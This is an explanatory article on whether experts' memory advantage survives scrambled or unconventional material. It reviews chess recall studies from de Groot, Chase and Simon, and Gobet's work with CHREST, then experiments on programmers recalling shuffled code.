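# Expert advantage on scrambled and unconventional material, from chess and programs to AI-generated work

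## What do experts see that novices do not?

The expert advantage is the difference in performance between people who have practised in a field for years and novices given the same task and material. In one of the oldest findings in research on expertise, a chess master who looks at a position from a real game for a few seconds can rebuild nearly all of it from memory, while a weaker player can rebuild only part of it. To find out where the advantage comes from, researchers often alter the material by putting the chess pieces on random squares, shuffling the lines of a computer program, or writing a program that runs correctly but breaks programming conventions. If the advantage disappears, it depended on something that the alteration removed. This matters in practice because experts now check work produced by AI systems, which may not follow the conventions that human experts learned from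 one another.

Most of the evidence comes from chess and programming. Chess has the Elo rating, a numerical scale of playing strength. *Memory for the Meaningless* (Gobet, 1998) lists experts at 2000 to 2200, masters at 2200 to 2400 and grandmasters above 2500, so a chess "expert" is weaker than a master. Most other fields have no comparable scale, and researchers sort people into two or three rough groups that are hard to compare across studies.

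### De Groot's recall task

The modern recall task goes back to Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who also played chess internationally. Between 1938 and 1943, he asked players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. The masters chose better moves but did not calculate more deeply. He came to suspect that they were better because of how they took in the board in the first seconds. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes the experiment he ran in 1944 to test this idea.

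De Groot tested four chess players on sixteen positions that a colleague had picked from obscure master games. The players were Max Euwe, a grandmaster; de Groot, who considered himself a weak master; a former champion of Utrecht; and a weaker club player. Each player saw a position for two to fifteen seconds, usually five or less, took about half a minute to collect his thoughts, and then dictated the position or rebuilt it on a board. He earned a point for each piece on its right square and lost points for pieces he misplaced, added or left out, with a few small adjustments. Over the fourteen positions that counted, Euwe averaged 93.4 per cent, de Groot 91.4, the Utrecht champion 69.6 and the club player 52.5. Euwe reproduced five positions perfectly and de Groot four; the other two reproduced none.

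The study had only four players, including de Groot, who designed it and whose wife ran his sessions. He conceded that more players would have been better, but thought the drop of about 22 points between master and non-master was too large to need further support. He had also given the two weaker players slightly longer to look at some positions, which should have narrowed the gap.

The players' comments are as useful as the scores. After viewing a 22-piece position for five seconds, Euwe reported that he had seen the pieces "always in complexes". For example, he had taken in the cramped area around the black king as a whole, although it held seven pieces of both colours. He also inferred part of the position. He knew that Black had three minor pieces (bishops and knights), and he had placed two of them. He remembered that something was blocking a square beside the king, so he concluded that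 it was the third.

### Chunks, schemas and templates

Later psychologists turned de Groot's "complexes" into the idea of a chunk. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, define a chunk as a symbol in long-term memory that a person can retrieve by a single act of recognition and then use as one unit. A standard example is a castled king with the pawns in front of it, which an experienced player sees as one thing and a beginner sees as a king, a rook and three pawns. Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016) sort out the word's other meanings in *What's in a Name?* Someone who memorises the binary string 0000011110010011 by converting it to 1939 is chunking deliberately. Chess players acquire most of their chunks automatically, through years of play and study, and this is the kind of chunking that matters for expertise. In either case, short-term memory holds a pointer to something already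 stored instead of all the elements.

Suppose a board has 25 pieces, and a master and a novice can each keep five units in mind. If each of the master's units is a chunk of five pieces, the master remembers all 25. If each of the novice's units is a single piece, the novice remembers only five, a fivefold difference in score despite identical capacity. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, used the same arithmetic to estimate chunk size. They reasoned that a master who can place 20 or more pieces, with room for only about five chunks, must be fitting four or five pieces into each. The figure of five chunks is not settled. Gobet favours three or four for visual material, which would make the chunks larger but would not change the argument.

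A schema is a more general structure with slots that the details of a particular case fill. It also supplies expected values for details the person has not yet seen. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* gives the example of a schema for stock-management programs. A programmer who has this schema and learns that an unfamiliar program manages stock already expects to find records and operations for creating, deleting and searching them.

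Experts' expectations can be wrong, as an accident in de Groot's experiment shows. The experimenter set up one position with a black pawn where a black bishop belonged. De Groot, who was the subject, saw the board for seven seconds and afterwards could not account for the bishop, which his knowledge of chess led him to expect. "A piece down is impossible," he reasoned, since no serious player would have carried on in such a position. He then considered each square where the bishop might be and ruled it out because a bishop there would have contradicted something he remembered about the position.

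Gobet and Simon propose that templates connect the two ideas. According to them, chunks that a master meets repeatedly grow into larger structures with a fixed core and variable slots. A template for a familiar opening might fix the central pawns and the castled king but leave open where one of the bishops stands. The master takes years to build the template but can fill its slots within seconds, which would explain how someone stores a whole position after a glance. Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, treat templates as a kind of schema and complain that definitions of all these terms vary from author to author.

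### Plans, conventions and beacons in programs

In programming, the equivalent of a schema is the programming plan, which represents a stereotyped piece of program. The simplest is the counter, a variable that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time something happens. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, compare variables to actors, who take different roles in different plays. The lines `Count := Count + 1` and `Sum := Sum + Num` have the same grammatical form, but the first belongs to a counter and the second to a running total. A reader who knows both plans knows what else to expect around each line.

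To make a program easy to read, programmers need shared habits for combining plans as well as the plans themselves. Soloway and Ehrlich call these habits "rules of programming discourse" in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*. One such rule is that a variable's name should reflect what the variable does. The programming language doesn't enforce this rule, so a counter named `Total` will work correctly but mislead most people who read the code.

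A beacon is a visible detail that suggests what a stretch of code is doing. The term comes from the researcher Brooks, whose model Détienne discusses. For example, the line `I := 1` can suggest a counter, and a reader who recognizes this will expect `I := I + 1` further down.

Détienne also describes a rival to the plan-based account, in which experts first pick out a program's control structure, such as its loops and conditional branches, and only then work out what those parts are for. On that view, an odd variable name should matter less and a tangled loop more.

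### The logic of the scrambled control

De Groot's scores do not by themselves show that chunks exist, because Euwe may simply have had a better general memory than the club player. The usual way to rule this out is to scramble the material by moving the pieces from a real position to random squares. The board still holds the same 25 pieces, but the familiar arrangement is gone. A master with a superior general memory should keep the same lead over the novice on the scrambled board, whereas a master who relies on chunks should lose most of it, because there is little left to recognise.

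De Groot and his students first ran this control in Amsterdam in 1964, and Chase and Simon's 1973 experiment made it famous. Gobet notes that it was also meant to separate the mind's fixed "hardware" from the knowledge stored in it, though he warns that this division may be too simple.

The invented numbers from earlier can also apply to the scrambled board. In the first row of the table, the master can remember 25 separate pieces. In the other two rows, the master and the novice can each remember five units.

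| Assumption | Real board (master, novice) | Scrambled board (master, novice) | Gap, real to scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better general memory | 25, 5 | 25, 5 | 20 to 20 |
| Chunks, and scrambling destroys them all | 25, 5 | 5, 5 | 20 to 0 |
| Chunks, and one of three pieces survives by luck | 25, 5 | 7, 5 | 20 to 2 |

The useful measure for comparing the explanations is how much the master's lead over the novice shrinks from real boards to scrambled ones. It shrinks by 0 in the first row, 20 in the second and 18 in the third. Statisticians call this kind of result an interaction, here between skill and material. The lead on real boards alone cannot decide between the explanations, because the master beats the novice there in every row. Nor can the fact that scrambled boards are harder, since they might be harder for everybody. Détienne describes the same prediction for programs. Breaking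 the usual plans should hurt experts more than novices, because novices have not yet learned those plans. However, if the altered material is so hard that everyone scores close to zero, the gap will narrow whichever explanation is right.

The gap shrinks in both the second and third rows, but it disappears only in the second. Experimenters can easily confuse the two results, which differ by only two pieces. With a handful of players, a real difference of two pieces will often fail to reach statistical significance, and readers may take "no significant difference" to mean no difference.

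The small lead that masters keep on scrambled boards also matters for theory. Gobet points out that random placement occasionally produces a familiar cluster of pieces, and that a player who knows more clusters is more likely to recognize it. Chunk theories therefore predict a small lead. Theories that explain mastery by large-scale knowledge, such as knowing which opening a position came from and what each side is trying to do, have more trouble explaining any lead, because a random position has no opening or plans behind it.

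### Three kinds of atypical material and four measures

Scrambled material departs furthest from what experts know. It consists of real elements in a meaningless arrangement. A scrambled chess position did not come from a game, and a program with its lines in random order does not work.

Unconventional material is unusual but still works. Soloway and colleagues give the example of a program that averages a list of numbers and stops when it reads 99999, which marks the end of the list and must not count towards the average. The ordinary version starts the sum and the count at 0 and leaves the marker out of both. The odd version starts the sum at −99999 and the count at −1, then adds in everything it reads, including the marker. For the input 4, 6, 99999, the sum is −99999 + 4 + 6 + 99999 = 10 and the count is −1 + 3 = 2, which gives the correct average of 5. They call programs of the ordinary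 sort plan-like and the odd sort unplan-like, and Soloway and Ehrlich's experiments used this contrast to test what programmers know. The odd version misleads readers who expect the sum and the count to start at 0.

Unfamiliar material is well formed and regular, but a particular expert has never learned its patterns. An example is a chess position from an opening that a master does not play. Another master may find the position ordinary, and the first could too after studying the opening, but neither is true of a scrambled board.

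The task researchers set matters as much as the material. Recall is reproducing the material. Comprehension is knowing what it does or how it works, which researchers can test by deleting a line of a program and asking for the missing code. Judgement is evaluating it, such as telling which side stands better in chess or which move is best. Error-finding is spotting what is wrong.

A player can remember most of a position and still miss the most important fact about it. In the 22-piece position that Euwe reproduced perfectly, Black was two minor pieces ahead. The Utrecht champion put seventeen pieces on their correct squares but believed the two sides had equal material. The club player placed only seven correctly, but he correctly reported that Black had three minor pieces to White's one.

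The expectations that make an error stand out can also lead experts to look for it in the wrong place. When de Groot looked at the board with the misplaced pawn, he first said that the position wasn't right, then asked about a different square.

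## Does a chess master's memory advantage vanish on random positions?

A chess master's memory advantage shrinks to roughly a fifth of its normal size on random positions, but it does not vanish. Many psychologists believed for more than twenty years that it vanished, largely because of an experiment with three players.

### Three players and four random boards

Chase and Simon tested a master, a Class A player (a strong club player, rated 1800 to 2000) and a beginner. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory, with no time limit. Each saw ten positions from real games, five middle games with about 25 pieces and five endgames with about 13. Each also saw four random boards, two with about 25 pieces and two with about 13.

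On real middle-game boards, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. On random boards, the master placed about 2, the Class A player 2.5 and the beginner 3. Chase and Simon concluded that memory for random positions had "no relation at all" to playing strength. But each random-board score is an average over two boards, so the master placed about 4 pieces correctly in total and the beginner about 6. Three more correct placements would have put the master ahead of the beginner.

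Few people questioned the result, because it was what they expected. Gobet recounts that de Groot and his students thought their own similar result from 1964 too obvious to publish. He thinks Chase and Simon's version became a classic because it vividly illustrated that expertise rests on knowledge. Textbooks repeated it, and some researchers still do. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, from 2021, states that the expert's recall advantage disappears on randomised boards, and *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems*, from 2024, describes masters and weaker players as "equally poor" at remembering them. Macmillan's textbook figure *Chess memory* departs from the old version and plots averages from thirteen experiments.

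### Thirteen experiments

In the 1990s, a computer simulation gave the first reason to doubt that a chess master's memory advantage vanishes on random positions. Gobet and Herbert Simon were building CHREST, a program that simulates chess memory by learning patterns from master games. As CHREST learned more patterns, its recall of real positions improved, as they expected, but its recall of random positions also improved slightly. Gobet calls this "a matter of serious concern", because the simulations were correct but contradicted the accepted finding. He and Simon went back to the published experiments to check which was right.

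Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected all thirteen experiments they could find in which players saw random boards with at least 20 pieces for ten seconds or less. Besides Chase and Simon's, the list included experiments by Frey and Adesman, by Gold and Opwis, by Pertti Saariluoma, and by Gobet and Simon themselves. The table shows the average number of pieces that each group placed correctly on random boards in seven of these experiments. Some experiments had only two groups.

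| Experiment | Players | Viewing time | Weakest group | Middle group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon, 1973 | 3 | 5 s | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Frey and Adesman, 1976 | 13 | 8 s | 2.0 | – | 2.5 |
| Saariluoma, 1984 | 4 | 5 s | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Gold and Opwis, 1992 | 40 | 10 s | 3.0 | – | 4.3 |
| Saariluoma, 1994 | 9 | 3 s | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Gobet and Simon, 1995 | 21 | 5 s | 3.4 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
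| Gobet and Simon, 1996 | 25 | 5 s | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The strongest group beat the weakest in twelve of the thirteen experiments. The exception was Chase and Simon's, the one that everybody cited.

Most of the original papers did not report the statistics needed to combine their results in the usual way, so Gobet and Simon counted how often the strongest group beat the weakest. If skill made no difference, either group would be equally likely to finish ahead in each experiment. Thirteen experiments can come out in 8,192 ways, and the strongest group wins twelve or more in 14 of them, so the probability of at least twelve wins by chance is 14/8192, or .0017. This calculation treats the experiments as independent, which is a little generous, since Saariluoma ran seven of them and Gobet and Simon three. A second test, which compared skill levels while allowing for differences between experiments,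 also found a reliable effect.

A small advantage remains on random positions. Players recalled roughly one more piece for every additional 400 Elo points, compared with about five more on positions from real games.

Only two of the thirteen experiments, Gold and Opwis's and one of Saariluoma's, found a statistically significant difference on random boards. A later experiment by Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, helps to explain why the others missed it. Among players of similar strength in that experiment, recall of random boards had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 pieces. Suppose a researcher compares four masters with four club players and the standard deviation is 1.5 pieces. The standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 1.1 pieces, so the masters would have to recall about 2.6 more pieces on average to reach the usual significance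 threshold. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of one piece, the researcher would need about 36 players in each group, more than any of the thirteen experiments had.

Stronger players' memory advantage on random boards grows with viewing time. Gobet and Simon varied the time from one second to sixty, and stronger players did better at every duration.

### Do masters simply guess more?

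The psychologist Neil Charness suggested to Gobet and Simon that masters might score a point or two higher on random positions simply because they guess better or put down more pieces when they are unsure.

Guessing more often would have led masters to put more pieces on wrong squares, but they made the fewest such errors in two experiments. In one, with five-second viewing, masters misplaced 2.4 pieces per random board, experts 5.5 and Class A players 3.9. In the other, the figures were 1.0, 3.1 and 3.4. The differences were not statistically significant. Gobet and Simon also thought it unlikely that strong players would guess better on random boards, because an earlier Dutch study by Jongman had found them no better than weaker players at guessing where pieces tend to stand in real games.

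Blind guessing also adds very little to a player's score. On a board with 25 pieces, a guess has a 25 in 64 chance of landing on an occupied square and then a 1 in 12 chance of naming the right piece in the right colour, which gives about 3 per cent overall. A player would have to put down some 30 extra pieces to gain one point, and Gobet and Waters got almost exactly this figure when they simulated it. They allow that informed guessing might do better. One grandmaster said after a random board that he didn't know what had been on it, but was sure there had been no knight. Such partial knowledge could improve a guess, but the player must have taken something in from the board to have it.

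### How chance patterns help

Chunk theories attribute masters' small advantage on random positions to familiar groups of pieces that appear by chance. Larger groups appear less often. In real games, white pawns often stand side by side on f2 and g2. On a random board with 25 pieces, six of them white pawns, the chance of this is 6/64 × 5/63, or about 1 in 134. The chance falls to about 1 in 2,100 if the pattern also includes a pawn on h2, and to about 1 in 127,000 if it includes the castled king on g1 as well.

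A player who knows a few hundred patterns will rarely find one in a random position. A master knows about 50,000 by the usual estimate, so he or she will more often find a familiar pair or trio of pieces and recall an extra piece or two. The advantage is much smaller than on real positions because the master's largest patterns hardly ever turn up.

The CHREST program carries out these steps. While learning, it moves a simulated eye over positions from master games and sorts the pieces near each point of fixation through a tree of tests. When a group doesn't match anything in the tree, CHREST adds a branch or adds detail to an existing one. In the recall task, it looks at a new board, stores the patterns it recognises in a small short-term memory, and rebuilds the board from them. Gobet ran versions with four short-term memory slots and 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 stored patterns. They recalled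 10.5, 15.6 and 20.3 per cent of the pieces on random boards, while Class A players, experts and masters had recalled 11.7, 17.0 and 23.7 per cent. Gobet matched program sizes to skill levels only loosely, so the steady rise in recall with more patterns is better evidence than the closeness of the program's percentages to the players'.

The human data don't fit this account perfectly. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested 25 players and treated pieces placed in quick succession as one chunk. If masters do better on random boards because they recognise more chance patterns, they should produce more or larger chunks there. But masters produced slightly fewer chunks than Class A players (1.2 against 1.8 per board), and the largest chunk averaged about four pieces at every skill level. Masters recalled more pieces, but the difference was not statistically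 significant in this experiment. Some chunks contained six or seven pieces, too many for all the chunks to be chance patterns. Gobet and Simon suggest that players also made up descriptions on the spot, such as three white pawns on a diagonal starting from a corner.

Masters may also know the empty board better than novices do. Saariluoma found that they were better at saying whether a named square, such as e4, is light or dark. A master who knows without thinking that two squares are a knight's move apart could use this to remember the pieces on them together, even if he had never seen them there.

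*Optimal forgetting* (2020), which treats memory as a form of compression, found the same result with a quite different kind of model, a neural network that has no list of stored chunks. The network's accuracy on random boards also rose with its expertise, but much less steeply than on real ones. So the small advantage on random boards fits chunking, but it would also fit other theories in which a player learns the regularities of real positions and a little of that learning still applies.

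Players start to benefit from familiar patterns early. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment with 51 university students who had six to 24 months of basic training. They already recalled real positions better than random ones after five seconds, and their recall of real positions predicted their estimated ratings better than tests of working memory or planning did. The "novices" in these experiments often know some patterns already, so the gap between them and masters is smaller than it would be for people who had never played.

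### Boards that are only partly wrong

Randomizing a position destroys nearly all its structure at once. To find out which parts of that structure matter, Gobet and Simon had their 25 players recall mirror images of real positions. When they flipped a board from left to right, every piece still attacked and defended the same pieces, and neither side's chances changed, except that a side occasionally lost the right to castle. But the pieces stood in different places, so a king that had castled on the right of the board was now on the left.

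Masters recalled 77.3 per cent of the pieces and Class A players 34.5 per cent on boards that were not flipped left to right. On flipped boards, masters recalled 62.9 per cent and Class A players 27.5 per cent. The masters' lead fell from about 43 percentage points to 35, although the flipped positions made just as much sense as chess. None of the players seems to have noticed how the boards had changed. Turning a board upside down, so that White's pieces stood where Black's usually do, made little difference, presumably because many formations are common on both sides. The left-right flip reduced recall about as much in CHREST, which stores every pattern with its exact squares, as it did in the players.

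Saariluoma had done the opposite, breaking up the overall position while keeping local patterns intact. He built boards from quarters of four different games, leaving each quarter in its original corner. These boards had no shared history or plan, yet players recalled them about as well as real positions. When he swapped quarters within a single board, players remembered the moved quarters even less well than random positions. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that in brief recall a master relies heavily on particular pieces standing on particular squares and doesn't need a coherent game around them.

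### Experts and the constraints of their field

In 1998 Kim Vicente and J. H. Wang offered a different explanation of these results in *An Ecological Theory of Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, based on the constraints in the material. A chess position is constrained at several levels, including the number of pieces each side can have, the ways they move, and the players' tactics, strategies and purposes. An expert who attends to these constraints can rule out most of the ways a board might look. If he sees that White is attacking on one wing, for instance, he can expect White's heavy pieces to be lined up there. Vicente and Wang called this the constraint attunement hypothesis. Its main prediction is that "the more constraint available, the greater the expertise advantage can be," and that material with no constraints should give experts no advantage.

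They also complained that theories like chunking had trouble with what they called contrived tasks, which are outside the expert's normal work, as reciting a board is for a chess player. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, replied that players learn patterns to choose moves, and that the patterns help in a memory test as a side effect.

Vicente and Wang's case was strong in several respects. Their hypothesis covers fields for which nobody has written a simulation. In *Memory recall in a process control system*, Vicente (1992) tested experts' and novices' memory for the behaviour of a simulated heating and water plant. By Simon and Gobet's account, the experts remembered the plant's final state better than the novices did, and accuracy fell from normal runs to faulty runs to physically meaningless ones, as one would expect if constraints matter. Simon and Gobet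 objected that the hypothesis needs extra assumptions in each field about which constraints are relevant, and that it cannot predict how large an advantage will be or how it will change with viewing time. They also pointed out that one of the ten experiments Vicente and Wang reviewed contradicted the hypothesis, as Vicente and Wang admitted.

Vicente and Wang observed that researchers had made "random" boards by moving the pieces of a real position to random squares, so each board still had one king of each colour, about six pawns a side and a plausible number of rooks. A master might know these proportions better than a club player and use them to fill gaps in memory. That could explain the small advantage that Gobet and Simon had found. Vicente and Wang proposed a test with both the pieces and their squares chosen at random. Masters should still do slightly better on these boards if chunking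 theories are right, but not if Vicente and Wang's hypothesis is.

### The test with fully random boards

Gobet and Waters ran that test with 36 players, from weak club players to seven grandmasters. Each player saw five boards of each kind in the table below, 25 in all, for five seconds each. To make a fully random board, the computer repeatedly picked an empty square and one of the twelve kinds of piece until it had placed enough pieces. The resulting boards look nothing like chess positions. One had two white kings and five white queens, and only about one in 34 would contain exactly one king of each colour.

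The last two columns show how many percentage points of recall players gained for every 100 points on the British rating scale, and how many CHREST gained over the same range. A hundred points is roughly the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster. The players' figures allow for differences in age and general visual memory.

| Board | How Gobet and Waters made it | Gain, players | Gain, CHREST |
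|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Position from a master game, unchanged | 35 | 33.1 |
| One-third random | Random pieces on random squares replace a third of the pieces | 11 | 21.6 |
| Two-thirds random | The same, for two thirds of the pieces | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Shuffled | The original pieces on random squares | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Fully random | Random pieces on random squares | 5.2 | 6.1 |

On fully random boards, the gain of 5.2 points, or about 1.25 pieces, was statistically significant, which counts against the prediction Vicente and Wang had made for their own test. Losing the normal mix of pieces seems to have reduced strong players' advantage only slightly, since the gains on shuffled and fully random boards did not differ reliably, although with 36 players the test could have missed a small difference. A rough conversion to Elo points, based on the group averages for both ratings, gives gains of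 about five pieces per 400 points on game positions, 0.8 on shuffled boards and 0.7 on fully random ones, close to what Gobet and Simon had estimated from the thirteen earlier experiments.

Gobet and Waters checked several other explanations. Stronger players did not score higher on a general test of visual memory, were no quicker with the mouse, and, if anything, found the random boards less interesting than weaker players did. The seven people who guessed most freely got no more pieces right than the others.

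Still, skill accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in recall of fully random boards, and the raw averages did not rise steadily with strength. Grandmasters recalled 14.8 per cent of the pieces, masters and experts 16.3, stronger club players 13.7 and weaker ones 12.0. The grandmasters were the oldest group, and older players tended to recall less on these boards, which may partly explain why grandmasters scored below masters and experts. Gobet and Waters also concede that masters might identify the symbols for the pieces faster, an advantage that would not depend on chunks.

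CHREST's predictions were least accurate for the boards that were only one-third random. It predicted that grandmasters would recall 53 per cent of the pieces, but they recalled 28. CHREST could still find and use many of its large patterns on these boards. The players saw all four kinds of altered board mixed together and may not have looked for such patterns. Some reported that they gave up on the whole board and concentrated on one row or one corner. When Gobet and Waters restricted the program to two rows, its results moved closer to the human ones. Experts who expect a meaningless position may therefore miss patterns they could have used.

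Vicente (2000), in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*, had meanwhile replied to Simon and Gobet and other critics. Gobet and Waters cite that reply for a possible defence of the hypothesis, which is that even a fully random position has ordinary pieces on an ordinary board, and experts could exploit their appearance as a constraint. They answer that club players have looked at the same pieces and boards, so the constraint should help them just as much. This seems right, and if defenders kept finding new constraints after each result, the hypothesis would predict little. The results still fit its broader claim well, since the players' advantage shrank in the order that Vicente and Wang would have expected as the boards lost their structure.

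### What players know besides patterns

Even on real positions, patterns may not fully explain the expert advantage. A "bad bishop" is a bishop hemmed in by its own pawns because they stand on squares of its colour. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* uses it as an example of a concept that a strong player can recognise in two positions that share no visible pattern. CHREST would not link the two positions, because it stores arrangements of pieces and contains no strategic knowledge.

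Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, gave 79 players tests of recall, chess knowledge (covering openings and strategy) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). They measured experience by asking how much the players had played and studied and by looking up their number of recorded tournament games. Knowledge correlated .67 with recall and explained 16 per cent of the variation in recall after they controlled for experience. Fluid intelligence explained another 13 per cent. Lane and Chang conclude that concepts and familiar patterns both support a player's memory.

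The study cannot fully separate the effects of concepts and patterns. Someone who learns more from each game will probably pick up more of both, and counting games and hours won't capture that difference. The result for fluid intelligence is also hard to reconcile with the view that chess memory depends on chess knowledge alone. But if concepts do help, shuffling the pieces takes away both concepts and familiar patterns as memory aids, because a concept such as a "bad bishop" means little when nobody is trying to win.

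## Does a programmer's memory advantage vanish when the lines are shuffled?

Programmers keep part of their memory advantage when the lines of a program are shuffled. The first experimenters reported that experienced programmers recalled shuffled programs no better than beginners did, but later experiments and a closer look at the early ones show that some advantage remains. Research on chess players followed much the same course. One reason programmers keep some advantage is that a line of code still means something after its neighbours have changed, which is much less true of a chess piece on a random square.

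### Shneiderman's two experiments

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at Indiana University, ran the earliest of these tests in the summer of 1974 and described it in *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior* (1976). In the test, 79 people studied two listings in FORTRAN, a language for scientific computing. One was a working program of 20 lines, and the other was 17 lines from a different program in random order. People had three minutes to memorise each listing and four minutes to write it down. A line counted only if it matched the original exactly and was in roughly the right place.

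| Group | People | Lines recalled, working program | Lines recalled, shuffled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to FORTRAN, first day of a course | 42 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| At the end of a first course | 10 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking more advanced courses | 18 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and faculty | 9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

Average recall of the shuffled lines rose with each level of experience, although Shneiderman wrote that people did "equally poorly" on them regardless of experience. The most experienced group recalled 7.1 more lines of the working program than people finishing a first course, and 1.8 more lines of the shuffled one, so about a quarter of the lead remained. Shneiderman noticed this small lead and suggested that experienced programmers remember a FORTRAN statement as one unit, while people new to the language have to remember each symbol in it.

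Critics objected that the two listings were different programs of different lengths, so in early 1975 Shneiderman tested 16 nonprogrammers and 16 experienced graduate students on a single 74-line program. Half of each group saw it in working order and half saw it shuffled. The nonprogrammers recalled an average of 13.1 lines of the working version and 10.1 of the shuffled one. The graduate students averaged 24.8 and 18.9, so their lead fell only from 11.7 lines to 8.8.

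Shneiderman counted this as support for chunking because the drop was statistically significant among the graduate students but not among the nonprogrammers. But that comparison doesn't show that one drop was larger than the other, and they were almost identical in proportion, with each group losing a little under a quarter of its score. He admitted that he had hoped for stronger results, and suspected that people had picked up easy points by writing down the program's many repetitive lines instead of working through it from the top.

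### What six experts remembered

McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, also used one program in both orders, this time 31 lines of ALGOL W. The 24 beginners were just starting their first course in the language, the 23 intermediates had just finished it, and the 6 experts taught it. Half of each group saw the working version, and the other half saw the lines in random order, each with its original indentation. Five times, everyone studied the program for two minutes and then spent three minutes writing down what they remembered.

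By the last trial, experts who saw the working version of the program recalled about 18 lines, intermediates 13 and beginners 7, based on adding up the paper's line-by-line results. On the scrambled version, McKeithen and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and beginners. The interaction between skill and version was F(2, 188) = 15.7. F compares the variation an effect accounts for with the variation left over, and it would have been close to 1 if scrambling had affected all three groups alike.

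McKeithen and colleagues tested only three of their six experts on the scrambled code, and compared them with twelve beginners. Even on the working version, where the experts ended up recalling more than twice as many lines as the beginners, the difference averaged over the five trials was only just significant (t = 2.4). The three experts could therefore have recalled several more lines than the beginners on the scrambled version without the test detecting it.

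The F value of 15.7 also makes the interaction look more certain than it was. Its second number, 188, is the degrees of freedom for the leftover variation, or how much independent information there is about it. With 53 people in six groups, a comparison between people should have 53 − 6 = 47. Multiplying 47 by four gives 188, the right number for comparing each person's five trials with each other. McKeithen and colleagues seem to have judged differences between people against the variation within people, which is usually smaller. The interaction is probably still real, since Shneiderman's first experiment also found one.

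The line-by-line results are more informative. In the working version, people at every level recalled short lines such as the opening `BEGIN`. Lines 10 to 12 form a nested loop that reads numbers into a table, a routine that ALGOL programmers often write. All three experts recalled its first two lines. Among the intermediates, 83 per cent recalled the first line and 92 per cent recalled the second. None of the beginners recalled the first and 17 per cent recalled the second, even after studying the program for ten minutes. Only the experts recalled much of a later loop that swaps values and starts the output.

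People at all levels overlapped more in which lines they remembered when the program was scrambled. The correlation between the lines experts recalled and the lines beginners recalled was .47 in the scrambled version and .23 in the working version. Both groups tended to remember some of the `END`s and two lines that set up the alphabet, which the shuffle happened to leave almost next to each other.

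However, the experts also recalled three lines near the top that the others more often missed. Two were `FOR I := 1 UNTIL TRIALS DO`, which starts a loop, and `BEGIN PTR := 1;`, which sets a counter to its first value. Both are familiar patterns that fit on a single line, so shuffling the lines leaves them whole. The shuffling by McKeithen and colleagues was like moving small groups of chess pieces around the board without breaking up the groups.

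Their second experiment shows what some of these patterns are. Twenty-two people, including all six experts from the first experiment, memorised 21 ALGOL W keywords and recited them 25 times. McKeithen and colleagues counted words as a chunk if a person always recited them together. Seven of the eight experts kept `IF`, `THEN` and `ELSE` together, and all eight kept `CASE` with `OF`. Only one of the eight beginners kept `IF`, `THEN` and `ELSE` together, and none kept `CASE` with `OF`. One beginner recited TRUE, IS, REAL, THEN, FALSE in sequence, apparently as part of a story. The beginners' recall was no less organised than the experts', but it followed English or alphabetical order, which is little help in remembering a program.

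The experts' lead on the working version grew with each trial, whereas in chess most of the difference is already present after the first look. McKeithen and colleagues suggest that expert chess players can recognise patterns on a board at a glance, but expert programmers need several readings to work out what a program does. If so, recalling a program depends partly on understanding it, and shuffling the lines makes it harder both to understand the program and to recognise familiar patterns.

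### Shuffling lines and shuffling modules

If experts remember a program as patterns several lines long, rearranging those patterns without breaking them up should do little harm to recall. Barfield tested this in 1986, and *Memory for the Random* (Gobet and Oliver, 2016) summarises the results. Barfield divided a 25-line BASIC program into modules, each a run of lines that belonged together. Some people saw the program in working order, some saw the modules in random order with the lines inside each one undisturbed, and some saw all the lines in random order. The 221 participants, in four groups ranging from nonprogrammers to computer science graduates, had three minutes to study the program and four to write it down.

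In Barfield's study, the experts recalled the program equally well with its modules in the right order or the wrong one. They recalled less with its individual lines shuffled, but still more than the nonprogrammers and the novices, who had taken one BASIC course. The order made no difference to how much those two groups recalled.

This is close to Saariluoma's result with chess boards assembled from quarters of different games. In both cases the experts seem to have relied on local patterns rather than the overall design. But a 25-line program has little overall design to disrupt. Guerin and Matthews also pointed out that Barfield never shuffled the lines within each module while keeping the modules in order, which would have been a useful comparison.

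Guerin and Matthews added that condition in 1990, with a much longer program of 116 lines in the business language COBOL. They tested 52 novices, who averaged half a year's programming experience, and 52 experts, who averaged 4.7 years. People scored highest on the working program, lower when the modules were out of order, lower still when the lines within each module were out of order, and lowest when both were. So module order did matter in a longer program, though less than the order of lines within modules. It is unclear whether experts still did better than novices when both were scrambled, because Gobet and Oliver write in one place that experts did better in all four conditions and in another that there was no difference in this one.

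Gobet and Oliver then tried to reproduce these results with CHREST, the program that had predicted a small advantage on random chess boards. They trained a "novice" version on one FORTRAN program and an "expert" version on 88, then tested how well each version recalled new programs. The expert version did better however they scrambled the material. It kept a small lead even when they shuffled every symbol, so that no line stayed intact. To check this last prediction, they tested nine programmers who knew C and nine novices, and again the programmers did better.

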